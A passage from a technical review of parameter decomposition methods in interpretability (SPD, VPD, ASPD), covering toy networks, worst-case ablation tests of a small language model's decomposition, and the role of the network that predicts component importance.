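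The directions of the two subcomponents have no particular meaning, since many pairs of rank-one matrices sum to the identity. SPD recovers the matrix as a whole, as a group of subcomponents that are always on together. Methods based on activations tend to keep cutting a linear map into finer pieces. Braun and colleagues had claimed that parameter decomposition would not, and this experiment supports that claim in a simple case.

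### Compressed computation and the size of the penalty

The next target model is the compressed computation network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD split its input matrix into 100 subcomponents, each of which serves one function and connects to the neurons with nearly the same weights as in the target model. When one input was set to 0.75 and the rest to 0, only the matching subcomponent of the input matrix had high importance. SPD split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents, and many of them were important for every such input. The researchers concluded that these 50 subcomponents form a single component of rank 50.

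SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix in this experiment, so it could not have found more than 100 in the input matrix, and that count is less impressive than it looks. The count of 50 for the output matrix is stronger evidence, because SPD left half of the available subcomponents unused.

These results depend on the weight β that SPD gives to the importance penalty. When β was too small, a single active feature switched on many subcomponents of the input matrix. When it was too large, the output matrix split into about one subcomponent per feature, the main importances fell far below 1, and the reconstruction losses rose.

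A single subcomponent is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it adds an amount a to an output, with no gate after it. With importance g, random masks cause an average squared error of a²(1 − g)²/3. Adding a penalty of βg² and minimizing the total gives

g = a² / (a² + 3β).

| Penalty weight β | g for a large effect (a = 1) | g for a small effect (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
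| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The penalty acts as a soft threshold on effect size. If it is too weak, small amounts of interference count as important, and if it is too strong, even essential subcomponents get low importance. A subcomponent's importance therefore depends partly on how much error the researchers are willing to accept.

Choosing β is still easier than choosing APD's k. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that any β slightly above zero would work in an ideal setting with no noise, where unused mechanisms had no effect on the output.

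For real networks, the paper recommends checking that at least some importances are 1 on most inputs, and that the reconstruction error is no larger than expected from interference between mechanisms. Another check is to insert an identity matrix into a language model and see whether SPD recovers it as one high-rank component. A slightly low importance does little harm, since g = 0.95 only means that a subcomponent can lose up to 5 percent of its strength. However, Goodfire, the company where the researchers continued this work, acknowledges in its summary, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, that SPD "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings.

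SPD gave similar results on two deeper versions of the network. One spreads the 50 neurons over two layers, and the other computes 102 functions with 51 neurons in three layers. SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix in the two-layer network and 500 in the three-layer network, so the number available no longer determined the result. For each function, it found subcomponents in the input matrices of every layer. The output matrices together formed one component in each network, with rank 50 in the two-layer network and rank 51 in the three-layer network.

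APD had worked poorly on anything deeper than two layers. SPD's results for these networks, however, varied with the random starting point, and in the two-layer network its subcomponents were slightly too strong, for reasons the researchers did not understand.

### The disagreement over the output matrix

APD had split the output matrix of the one-layer network into 100 pieces, roughly one for each function. The researchers say they did not know at first whether this was correct or whether the matrix was a single mechanism. They now attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen k. They note that SPD reconstructs the network's computation more cleanly and that its masks don't show the mixing of functions found in some APD components. SPD's answer also agreed better with a mathematical theory of such networks that they had not yet published.

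A rough count supports the explanation based on k. Each input to the network has one active feature on average, and about 63 percent of inputs have at least one. If the output matrix were a separate component, APD would have to select it on those 63 percent of inputs, as well as one component per active feature. It would then need 1.63 components per input on average, but it could select only 1.28. Giving each function its own slice of the output matrix would fit within the limit. SPD made a similar split when its penalty was too large, which also suggests that the 100 pieces result from too much pressure to select few components.

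Geometry also gives a reason to expect a single component. Each function produces its own pattern of activity in the 50 neurons. One function's output piece can be ablated without affecting the output while another function is active only if the direction the piece reads is at right angles to the other function's pattern. No nonzero direction can be at right angles to all 99 other patterns if these span all 50 dimensions, and no ReLU follows the output matrix to remove what is left over. The input matrix doesn't have this problem because it reads 100 features from a space of 1,000 dimensions, where each piece can read a direction at right angles to the other 99 features.

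A critic commenting on the post announcing *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argued that the input matrix is the easy part of the network, and that SPD reveals "absolutely nothing" about the output matrix, which is the interesting part. The critic expected SPD to have trouble with all the output matrices in a transformer's neuron layers, because they also connect directly to the model's predictions.

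Someone who was apparently one of SPD's developers replied that reading out each function's result separately would be very noisy. A network that packs many computations into few neurons should therefore often use its output matrix as one global linear map, and SPD should show this. The developer said they had assumed the opposite in earlier theoretical work, until Linda Linsefors corrected the assumption.

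The geometry favours SPD on the narrow question of which split passes the ablation test. But a rank-50 component that is always on is a very coarse description, and the critic is right that it explains little about how the matrix turns neuron activity into 100 answers. Selecting components for each input adds almost no information for this kind of matrix, because the selection is nearly always the same. But that also makes the matrix an easy case for an account based on weights, since the network applies the same linear map to every input.

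The critic also argued that the compressed computation network probably doesn't compute in superposition in the sense that SPD's theory assumes, and the developer agreed that this made it a weaker testbed than the team had hoped. The critic then suggested that SPD might be unable to split a matrix into more pieces than its larger dimension. None of the toy results rule this out. The superposition model has five pieces in a matrix whose larger dimension is five, and the compressed computation network has 100 in one whose larger dimension is 1,000. The developer saw no reason for such a limit and reported exceeding it in a tiny language model, but called that result "very preliminary".

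## Testing the selection with worst-case ablations in a language model

A selection can reproduce a network's output and still misdescribe how the network computes it. SPD's random masks can miss the most damaging combinations of ablations, so VPD adds masks optimized to do as much damage as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a small language model. They had no known mechanisms to compare the components with, so they had to rely much more on the ablation test.

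### How a lookup table can pass for an explanation

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme version of the expert-network example, with one invented component for every training input. Each component has an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others, and is chosen so that the network gives the right output on that input when it runs with this component alone. As in the earlier example, a last component that is never selected makes the components sum to the target model's weights. This decomposition reproduces the target model's output on every training input, but it is only a list of answers, which anyone could write without looking inside the model.

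Suppose the target model computes f(x) = wx + b with w = 2 and b = 0, and the data are the inputs 1, 2 and 3. A lookup table for this model could consist of four components:

| Component (w, b) | Selected on | Contribution to the output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | x = 1 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | x = 2 | 4 |
| (0, 6) | x = 3 | 6 |
| (2, −12) | never | −10 |

The four components sum to the original model's weights, (2, 0), so all four together give the correct output of 2 on the input 1. The selected component alone also gives 2. A researcher who tried only these two cases would find nothing wrong. However, restoring just the second component changes the output to 6, and restoring just the last one changes it to −8. The decomposition with (2, 0) as its only component has nothing unselected to restore. It also gives the right answer on x = 4, for which the lookup table has no entry.

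Random masks would reveal the errors in a table this crude, with a mean squared error of about 12.7 at x = 1. Worst-case masks are meant to catch subtler errors that random masks could miss.

The strict ablation test also determines whether explanations of single inputs can be combined. Suppose the components in S₁ explain the output on one input and those in S₂ explain it on another. If each explanation holds whatever masks the unselected components take, the network should give the right output on both inputs when it runs with all the components in S₁ and S₂, because the components added to each set make no difference on that set's input. In the lookup table, however, combining the components for inputs 1 and 2 gives (0, 6), which outputs 6 on both instead of 2 and 4.

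Bushnaq and colleagues hope to start by explaining single prompts, merge those explanations into accounts of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually cover the whole model. This matters for the objection about input-dependent computation, because if the selections didn't combine, there would be a separate explanation for every input and still no account of the weights. The researchers say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this plan.

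### What VPD adds to SPD

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, mask formula and auxiliary network for predicting causal importance, but in a language model it selects subcomponents separately at each token position. A subcomponent can be important at one token and unimportant at the next, so a masked forward pass uses a different version of each weight matrix at every position. With the 38,912 subcomponents in this decomposition, a 512-token passage has almost 20 million importance values.

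The biggest change is the adversarial loss. A subcomponent's mask is still g + (1 − g)r, but r now comes from an optimizer as well as from random draws. The optimizer uses gradient ascent. It computes how the model's prediction error changes with each r, moves every r in the direction that increases the error, and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. In the closed-gate neuron from the previous section, the correct g for the important piece was 0.5. Under the same small penalty, random masks left it at 0.41, and the worst mask would push it to 0.4996.

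VPD carries the values of r over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step, because restarting the search on every batch would be slow. It also keeps SPD's random masks, with the same weight as the adversarial ones, because they prevent training from stalling early on and from neglecting average cases. Both the random and adversarial losses mask a random subset of the model's matrices at each step. SPD ran an extra forward pass for every matrix, which would require 24 extra passes per step here.

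VPD also deals more strictly with whatever the subcomponents leave out. SPD's subcomponents only approximately sum to the original weights. VPD defines a remainder component for each matrix,

Δ = W − Σ UVᵀ,

which makes the total exact. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the random and adversarial masks can remove or restore it freely. This prevents it from doing hidden work, as the component (2, −12) did in the lookup table. Since a remainder can have a high rank, and so can be more complicated than any subcomponent, VPD adds a penalty on its size.

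The last major addition is a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. Having rank one does not guarantee that a subcomponent does only one job. If two unrelated mechanisms read the same direction, or write to the same direction, their sum is also a rank-one matrix. SPD's importance penalty gives no reason to separate them, because the merged piece is important exactly when one of the two would have been. VPD therefore adds up gᵖ for each subcomponent over all positions in a batch, calls the total s, and charges a further penalty proportional to

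s × log₂(1 + s).

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 at 1,000 positions has a frequency penalty of about 9,970. Two subcomponents that each have an importance of 1 at 500 positions have a combined penalty of about 8,970, so splitting lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by description length, since a subcomponent that the network uses more often has to be specified more precisely to keep the total error low. They are not confident that the logarithm is the best choice, and they saw signs that some subcomponents still had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activations pointed along the reading vector or against it.

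The exponent p in the importance penalty falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Splitting importance evenly between two redundant subcomponents gives a smaller penalty than assigning it all to one when p = 2, but a penalty about 1.5 times as large when p = 0.4. By the end of training, the penalty therefore favors marking one subcomponent as fully important and dropping the other.

### The decomposed language model

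The target model is a four-layer transformer with about 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed 24 of its weight matrices, which contain about 28 million parameters, but not the matrices that convert tokens into activations and activations into predictions.

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. Just under 10,000 remained "alive", meaning their mean importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 percent, had an importance above zero at a given position. This works out to between eight and nine per matrix, whereas each full matrix can have a rank of up to 768. The second layer had 848 live subcomponents and used 19 of them per position, while the last layer had 3,472 and used 92.

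A small selection is only useful if it reproduces the model's behaviour. Researchers usually measure this in a language model with cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Bushnaq and colleagues also report "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its training that the target model had completed when it reached the same cross-entropy. Every row below the first omits the remainder component.

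| Weights used | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used directly as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

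The two measures give different impressions because language models improve quickly early in training and then very slowly. When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth, yet the target model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12 percent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a well-known sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, recovered 10 percent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They caution that such comparisons depend on how efficiently each model was trained.

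Random masks do better than the selected subcomponents alone by 0.1, whereas the two would give the same result if the unselected subcomponents made no difference. Random masks leave each subcomponent with g = 0 at half strength on average, so the unselected ones together still contribute something to the predictions. Part of the gap may also come from training, which includes random masks but never runs the model with only the selected subcomponents. The researchers deliberately left that case out because a decomposition could score almost perfectly on it by "cheating", much as a lookup table does.

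### How the selection holds up under attack

To evaluate the finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues ran a new attack on 128 passages of 512 tokens. The attack could use any masks the importances allowed. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when the masked model and the target model make the same predictions and rises as the masked model gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the target model.

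| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the masked model can still produce text that makes some sense. After 160 steps, it does far worse than a model that gives all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability, which would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. A better attack might find even worse masks, so each figure in the table is a lower bound on the damage that the allowed masks can do.

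Decompositions trained without the adversarial loss also did worse than random guessing under attack, which was the main reason for adding that loss. VPD makes the failure harder to find but has not removed it. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents still control the model's output, so by the strict definition of causal importance, many of the importances must be too low.

### Whether VPD invents narrow pieces

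The lookup table is the extreme form of a familiar problem, feature splitting. In some interpretability methods, such as transcoders, a larger dictionary of features splits one broad feature into several narrow ones, each for a particular context. A transcoder is a wide substitute for one of a model's neuron layers, trained to give the same output while using only a few features at a time. A per-layer transcoder replaces one layer, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several.

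Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents as in the main decomposition. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents became active at least once per million tokens. (The figure of 10,000 above is based on a different cutoff.) The quality of the reconstruction and the number of subcomponents in use at a time also changed little. By contrast, when the researchers enlarged the transcoders from about 4,000 features to 32,000, nearly all of the new features came into use.

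This is good evidence that spare capacity does not cause VPD to split mechanisms, as expected given that random masks penalize the directional pieces of the identity matrix. However, a stable count doesn't show that the pieces are the right ones, because a method that consistently merged mechanisms in the same way would also produce a stable count.

The experiments also led to a correction of an earlier result, in which SPD split an output matrix into too many pieces when its importance penalty was too high. The researchers later found that their formula had allowed slightly negative masks, and the splitting largely disappeared once they prevented these. The earlier result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that too much pressure towards small selections causes splitting.

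VPD's advantage over transcoders in reconstruction is less clear than its advantage in splitting. With each method's usual training, VPD made better predictions for a given number of active pieces. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods on the same objectives, VPD was no longer consistently better, although its results depended less on the choice of objective.

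### Six subcomponents or 150

An experiment on a single sentence shows that a small selection can mislead. After "The princess lost", the target model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances, requiring only that the model still give "her" a high probability.

They did this in two ways. The first used the importances as masks, so it only tested whether the selected pieces could produce "her" on their own. The second used random and adversarial masks, as in VPD's main training. The table shows the probability of "her" under each kind of mask.

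| Training of the importances | Subcomponents kept | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Six subcomponents can produce the prediction "her", but they don't counteract the parts of the model that favour other words. They form two short paths through the network that are easy to interpret, and they still work when "lady" replaces "princess". However, they give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which is a reason to doubt that they fully explain the prediction. When the attack restores some of the parts that favour other words, the probability of "her" falls almost to zero.

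Random masks did not reveal the problem. They gave the six subcomponents an even better score than the importances did, and training with random masks alone produced a selection of 14 subcomponents for which the attack also lowered the probability below 0.0005. The result was similar for "The prince lost", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Training with adversarial masks kept 160 subcomponents, and the attack lowered the probability to 0.383. Of the 160, 95 also appeared at the same positions in the selection for the princess prompt.

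Some of the difference between 6 and 150 comes from the settings, because the penalty on importance was about eleven times heavier in the first kind of training than in the second. The larger selection isn't a complete account either. The attack on it took only four steps, and a longer one might well push the probability below 0.443. Without the attack, the selection gives "her" a probability of 1.000, because the training rewards a high probability rather than a match with the model's 0.586.

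Even so, an attack of only four steps is enough to refute the claim that the six subcomponents are the whole mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, in which people look for the smallest part of a network that can still perform a task. They conclude that such a search can find parts that are sufficient for the output without finding everything the network uses.

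### Whether complete robustness is too much to ask

VPD's decomposition failed the strict test, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that no decomposition should have to survive every possible ablation. They reason that when a model packs more circuits into a layer than the layer has neurons, each idle circuit adds a little interference to the output. This interference normally cancels out, but ablations chosen adversarially can prevent that.

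Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to an output, with random signs. Their total is typically around 0.1. An attacker who removes every circuit with a negative sign leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which add up to 5. It would be odd to conclude from this that all 10,000 circuits are important on this input. On another input, where the signs are different, removing the same circuits would typically leave a total of only 0.07.

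This is a good argument against letting the attacker choose new masks for each input, and the researchers don't allow that. In their evaluation, each subcomponent has the same r in all 128 passages. In the example with 10,000 circuits, an attacker who had to use one mask for 128 inputs with independent signs could raise the average total to about 0.35, rather than 5. The restriction removes most of what the attacker could gain from random interference.

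But the KL divergence of 40.2 comes from an attack already under this restriction, so interference that varies randomly from text to text is unlikely to explain most of it. The arithmetic is only suggestive, because later layers in a real network can amplify small errors, and interference may not be independent across texts. If it is consistent across texts, it looks more like what Bushnaq and colleagues call a systematic defect, which they want the attack to find. Applying the masks to new passages would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

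They have a second reason to think the test may be too strict. VPD lets the attacker ablate every rank-one subcomponent separately, even if several belong to one mechanism, because it groups them into larger components only after training. If two subcomponents of the same mechanism cancel out on some input, removing the whole mechanism would be harmless, but the attacker can remove just one. How often this happens in the language model is unknown.

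Bushnaq and colleagues propose a practical standard that a decomposition should survive the ablations people are likely to make, rather than be completely robust. For example, someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology would ablate the subcomponents that matter in biological texts and hope that the model's behavior on other texts didn't change. The resulting mask would be very unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated input.

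The standard is reasonable, but the reported figures don't show whether VPD meets it. The result for random masks covers typical partial ablations, whereas an edit removes a group of related subcomponents completely, and combining two explanations restores subcomponents that are important on some other input. Both cases lie somewhere between a random mask and the worst one. The researchers suggest that future attacks could focus on combinations of subcomponents that matter elsewhere in the same batch. This would come closer to testing whether explanations can be combined.

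Their one editing experiment gives limited support. They chose a subcomponent that is important at the start of emoticons and changed its writing vector so that the model would continue with the letter "o". The edit worked and had smaller side effects on unrelated text than a conventional fine-tuning method trained on ten examples, but the same method trained on 947 examples did better. The researchers describe the case as cherry-picked because the model happened to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

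### Tests on other models

Later work has extended VPD's approach and also raised doubts about it. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the parts of a model that handle chosen inputs and leave everything else to one large catch-all component. They extracted the part of a four-layer transformer that processes CSS, the code that styles web pages, with about 7 percent of the computation that fully decomposing the model had taken. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorized sequences with negligible side effects on other inputs. These results are encouraging for the practical standard, but they are not an independent replication, since Sharkey also helped develop VPD.

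Any combination of unselected pieces should be removable. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this requirement as "only partially satisfied" in VPD's decomposition, which agrees with the attack results above.

Cao and colleagues ran VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. ASPD learns features of the activations together with pieces of the weights, and uses the same signal to switch on a feature and its matching piece. In one test, they gave another language model four texts on which one piece was active and one text on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. In another test, they deleted the pieces with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and measured how far the damage was confined to that feature, compared with deleting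 random pieces.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Odd one out, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Precision relative to random deletion, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision relative to random deletion, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were hardly more coherent than chance, and deleting them was no more precise than deleting random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD's components about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders in their own small model, once they ignored importances below 0.1. When Cao and colleagues applied the same cutoff, the coherence score rose to 0.53 for GPT-2 small but only reached 0.22 and 0.26 for the two larger models.

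The developers of a competing method produced these results, using the same weight for the importance penalty in all three models. Bushnaq and colleagues say this weight usually needs the most careful tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the penalty automatically during training, but VPD still performed poorly on the larger models. The deletion test is the more serious result for VPD, because deleting chosen pieces is the kind of ablation that the practical standard is supposed to cover.

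The comparison doesn't show which method selects pieces more faithfully, because it doesn't measure how much worst-case masks change the model's output. ASPD doesn't train for robustness to these masks. When Cao and colleagues added a random-ablation loss to a transcoder they had recast as a form of parameter decomposition, its score on the odd-one-out test fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 for Qwen-3-8B. Removing the ablation losses from a modified version of VPD made its pieces slightly more coherent in the two larger models but less coherent in GPT-2 small, and made edits less precise in all three. Cao and colleagues still think training on ablations could make pieces easier to edit independently, but they are unsure whether it is possible in practice to obtain pieces that can be removed in any combination.

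## The network that predicts which components matter

VPD's importance values come from a second neural network, the selector, which has about eight times as many weights as the language model it helps to explain. This strengthens form 3 of the objection, that the input-dependent part of the computation may have moved out of the weights and into whatever selects the components. But even a tiny selector can perform computation that belongs to the network under study, so the selector's size matters less than it seems to.

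### How a selector can take over a network's work

A network might compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). It also has a direct connection from input to output, whose trained weight is 0. The obvious decomposition has one piece per neuron, and the selector marks the first neuron's piece when x is positive and the second neuron's when x is negative.

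A misleading decomposition also splits the direct connection's weight of 0 into two pieces, +1 and −1. The selector marks only the +1 piece when x is positive and only the −1 piece when x is negative, and it never marks either neuron. The marked piece still outputs |x|, each input still needs one piece, and the pieces still sum to the original weights. But the selector determines the sign of x, which the ReLU gates do in the real network.

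| Pieces in use at x = 1 | Output |
|---|---|
| +1 piece only (the selection) | 1 |
| All four pieces | 1 |
| +1 piece and first neuron | 2 |
| +1 piece and −1 piece | 0 |

Only the last two rows show a problem. Random masks on the unmarked pieces give a mean squared error of 1/6 at x = 1. To remove that error, the selector would have to mark the +1 piece, the −1 piece and the first neuron, whereas the obvious decomposition needs only one piece. Training with random masks therefore discourages this solution.

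Detecting a sign takes very little computation, so even a small selector could contribute to the answer. A large selector doesn't need to work out the answer itself, because VPD's selector runs after the target model has processed the text. Its input includes activations from the last layer, where the model has almost finished its prediction, so in principle it could pass that prediction back to the first layer through its choice of pieces.

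VPD selects an average of 205 of the 9,972 live subcomponents at each position. The choice of which 205 can carry about 1,400 bits of information, more than enough to identify one of the model's 50,277 possible tokens, which takes fewer than 16 bits.

### Why a subcomponent's own activation is not enough

APD's selector has no learned parts. It uses gradient attributions, which are unreliable but reflect what the rest of the network does with a component's output.

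SPD's learned selector receives much less information. Each subcomponent has its own very small neural network, which predicts the subcomponent's importance from a single number, the subcomponent's reading V·x. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* says that any function could make this prediction in theory.

In the toy model of superposition, one number is enough to predict whether an input-matrix subcomponent matters, because the subcomponent's reading is nonzero only when its feature is active. The subcomponents of the inserted identity matrix are also easy to predict, because they matter on nearly every input.

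But one number isn't enough for the closed-gate neuron from the section on SPD. There, subcomponent A's −2 outweighed subcomponent B's +1, and A had an importance of 0.5. If B contributed 1.5, A's importance would have to be 0.75, and if B contributed nothing, it could be 0. A's own reading is the same in all three cases. The SPD paper predicts that other models will need more expressive selectors, and suggests giving each small network the readings of all the subcomponents.

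In attention, the missing information may be at another position in the text. The example in the first section had a query of 2 and keys of 1 and 0, which gave attention shares of 0.88 and 0.12. Deleting the query piece that produces the 2 would change both shares to 0.5. If both keys were 1, the shares would be 0.5 with or without the piece. The piece therefore matters only in the first case, although its reading is the same in both.

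Whether a key matters can depend on later text. A key of 1 affects the attention pattern if some later position has a query of 2, but not if all the later queries are 0. In a language model like VPD's target, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so a selector that uses only the activations where the key is computed can't determine which queries will follow.

The same is true of other matrices, because VPD requires the masked model to match the target model's predictions at every position. A neuron-layer subcomponent that helps represent "princess" as female may affect the prediction of a pronoun two words later. Its importance at "princess" then depends partly on whether the text reaches a point where a pronoun could come next.

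### Selectors that compare positions

Christensen and Smith ran into this problem when they adapted SPD to transformers. In their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more at "manager" than the first. If the two have the same activations, separate small networks have to give both occurrences the same importance. The problem is especially clear for value matrices, since a head can attend to one of two identical value vectors and ignore the other.

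The solution was to put a small single-head attention layer in front of SPD's networks. The layer combines information from across the text, including learned information about positions, and attaches the result to the activations at each position. Each subcomponent's small network then predicts that subcomponent's importance from both. On 1,024-token texts, training ran at six steps per second with an efficient version of this layer, compared with ten when the networks received only the activations at their own position.

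One test of this selector used a two-layer model with only attention layers. Each input is a random sequence with a special marker token at a random position and again at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed the first marker. The first layer's value matrix receives the same activations at both markers, because the model adds position information only to queries and keys. Even so, the selector marked one value subcomponent as important at the first marker and none at the second.

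The selector could have distinguished the two markers by position alone, since the second is always the last token. The first query matrix is a better test. There, it chose a query subcomponent every time at the token after the first marker, but only about once in a thousand at other random tokens. The token after the marker could be almost anything in the vocabulary, so the selector had to identify it from the marker before it.

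The experiment doesn't show that this design works in a language model. When Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small, they used the simpler selector without the attention layer and trained on just two sentences.

VPD replaces the many small networks with a single transformer that predicts every importance value at once. Bushnaq and colleagues collect the activations entering each of the 24 decomposed matrices, rescale them, and join them into one list of 27,648 numbers per position. The transformer compresses this list to 2,048 numbers and passes it through eight layers. It then produces 38,912 outputs, one for each subcomponent, and limits each to between 0 and 1.

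Unlike the target model, the selector attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones, probably because the importance of keys and values depends on what comes later, as in the examples above.

Multiplying the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list gives the selector's approximate size, excluding biases and normalization weights, which are comparatively few.

| Part of the selector | Calculation | Weights (millions) |
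|---|---|---|
| Input projection | 27,648 × 2,048 | 56.6 |
| Attention, eight layers | 8 × 4 × 2,048² | 134.2 |
| Neuron layers, eight layers | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268.4 |
| Output head | 2,048 × 38,912 | 79.7 |
| Total | | 539.0 |

The target model has only about 67 million parameters. By the same arithmetic, all the subcomponents' U and V vectors together contain about 121 million numbers, so the selector is more than four times as large as the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger target models to need larger selectors.

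The gate in ASPD, the rival method from Cao and colleagues, is much simpler. It scores each piece from the activations at one token and switches on those with the highest scores, 32 per token on average in their main comparison. For one GPT-2 matrix with 2.4 million weights, the gate still needs about 19 million weights to compute a linear score for each of 24,576 pieces, again about eight times as many as the matrix has. But each score depends on a single direction in the activations, which a researcher can examine.

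ASPD can use a simpler gate because its task is easier. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of one matrix at one token, so a key piece can count as active even if no later query matches it. ASPD also doesn't require the pieces to sum to the original matrix or to survive ablation. This leaves its gate freer than VPD's selector to add computation of its own, although that computation would be easier to inspect.

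### Whether the selector belongs to the explanation

One reply to form 3 is that the selector only predicts the results of ablations, which anyone can check by running the ablated model. How the selector arrived at a prediction doesn't affect whether it is true. Deleting the selector also doesn't change how the target model runs.

The selector's access to later tokens supports this reply. The target model processes the first six tokens of a text the same way whatever the seventh token is, but the importances at those six positions may change with the seventh. An importance value therefore describes how the model's output on the whole text depends on a subcomponent at that position, and can't describe a switch that the model sets there.

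This reply works only if the predictions are correct, and the worst-case ablations in the previous section show that many are not. The selector also affects the subcomponents themselves, because VPD trains the two together. If an elaborate selector makes a misleading set of subcomponents look good during training, deleting the selector afterwards doesn't correct them.

A second reply is that the selector isn't needed to analyze a single prompt. One can freeze the subcomponents and optimize the importances directly, as in the pronoun experiments. This removes the worry that the selector, a network with 539 million weights, is computing the answer itself. But the importances are optimized to produce a given answer, so the resulting selection can still supply part of it.

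Results from Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that frozen subcomponents leave enough freedom for this. The six subcomponents fitted to "her" after "The princess lost" gave "her" a higher probability than the full model does. Six other subcomponents, fitted to "his" after "The prince lost", made the model predict "his" even when the prompt was about a princess.

The researchers suggest that the model predicts male pronouns by default unless something contradicts them, which would explain the second result. But the prompt contained the word "princess", and the choice of six subcomponents was enough to override it. So selection alone can change the model's answer, even when all the selected subcomponents come from a fixed decomposition of its own weights.

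That doesn't mean VPD's main selector does the same. The optimizer fitted both groups of six without random or worst-case masks and only had to make one word likely, whereas VPD's main training penalizes any departure from the target model's probabilities. The model also predicts the next token less well with only the selected subcomponents than it does in full. If the selector were passing on the actual next token, which it receives as part of the later text, those predictions would probably be better than the full model's.

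The strongest reply is Apollo Research's argument that a selector can't do useful computation if every unmarked component can take any mask without changing the output. A much cruder selector that marked many extra components, or even all of them, would then produce the same output. Tailoring the selection to each input would only shorten the explanation.

This argument still has a gap when pieces are redundant. Suppose either of two pieces is enough to produce the correct output, as in min(1, m₁ + m₂) from the section on SPD. A selector could mark the first piece as important in texts about France and the second in all other texts. Both selections would pass the strict test, even though the target model makes no such distinction between the pieces. A researcher who looked at where the first piece was marked important would wrongly conclude that it was related to France.

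VPD's frequency penalty even favours this arrangement, because neither piece is then important all the time. The number of such redundant pieces in a real language model is unknown. Linear maps don't create the problem, since removing part of a linear map generally changes its output.

### How to test a selector

If a larger selector gives better results, it could be predicting importances more accurately, or it could be contributing more to the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated designs would make better predictions, so this question is likely to come up with future versions of the method. To answer it, one could freeze the subcomponents, train selectors of several sizes, and compare their results when they mark the same number of subcomponents.

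A larger selector is probably making better predictions if it lowers the error both with the marked subcomponents alone and under worst-case masks. If it lowers only the first error, it is probably supplying something the subcomponents lack. In the absolute-value network, for example, the +1 and −1 pieces give a perfect result on their own, but worst-case masks can still change the output from 1 to 0 or 2.

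A more direct test would use pairs of prompts that differ in one word. A researcher could select every subcomponent needed for either the princess prompt or the prince prompt, and run both prompts with this combined selection. If the subcomponents detect the difference between the two words, the model should still give close to its normal probabilities for "her" and "his". If the difference came from the separate selections instead, combining them would remove it, and at least one prediction should change.

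It would also help to compare the selector's predictions with importances optimized directly for the same text. The optimization would have to use the same masks and penalties as VPD's main training and match all of the model's predictions, not just one chosen word. The importances that differ most between the two would be the ones to check by ablation.

These comparisons might not detect a selector that divides redundant subcomponents by topic, because its selections give the right output. One could test for this by keeping the subcomponents fixed and retraining the selector from several random starting points. If one selector selects a subcomponent only for texts about France, and another with equally low losses selects it for texts about cooking, the apparent topic comes from the selector, not the target model.

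## Query and key weights: how the input decides where attention goes

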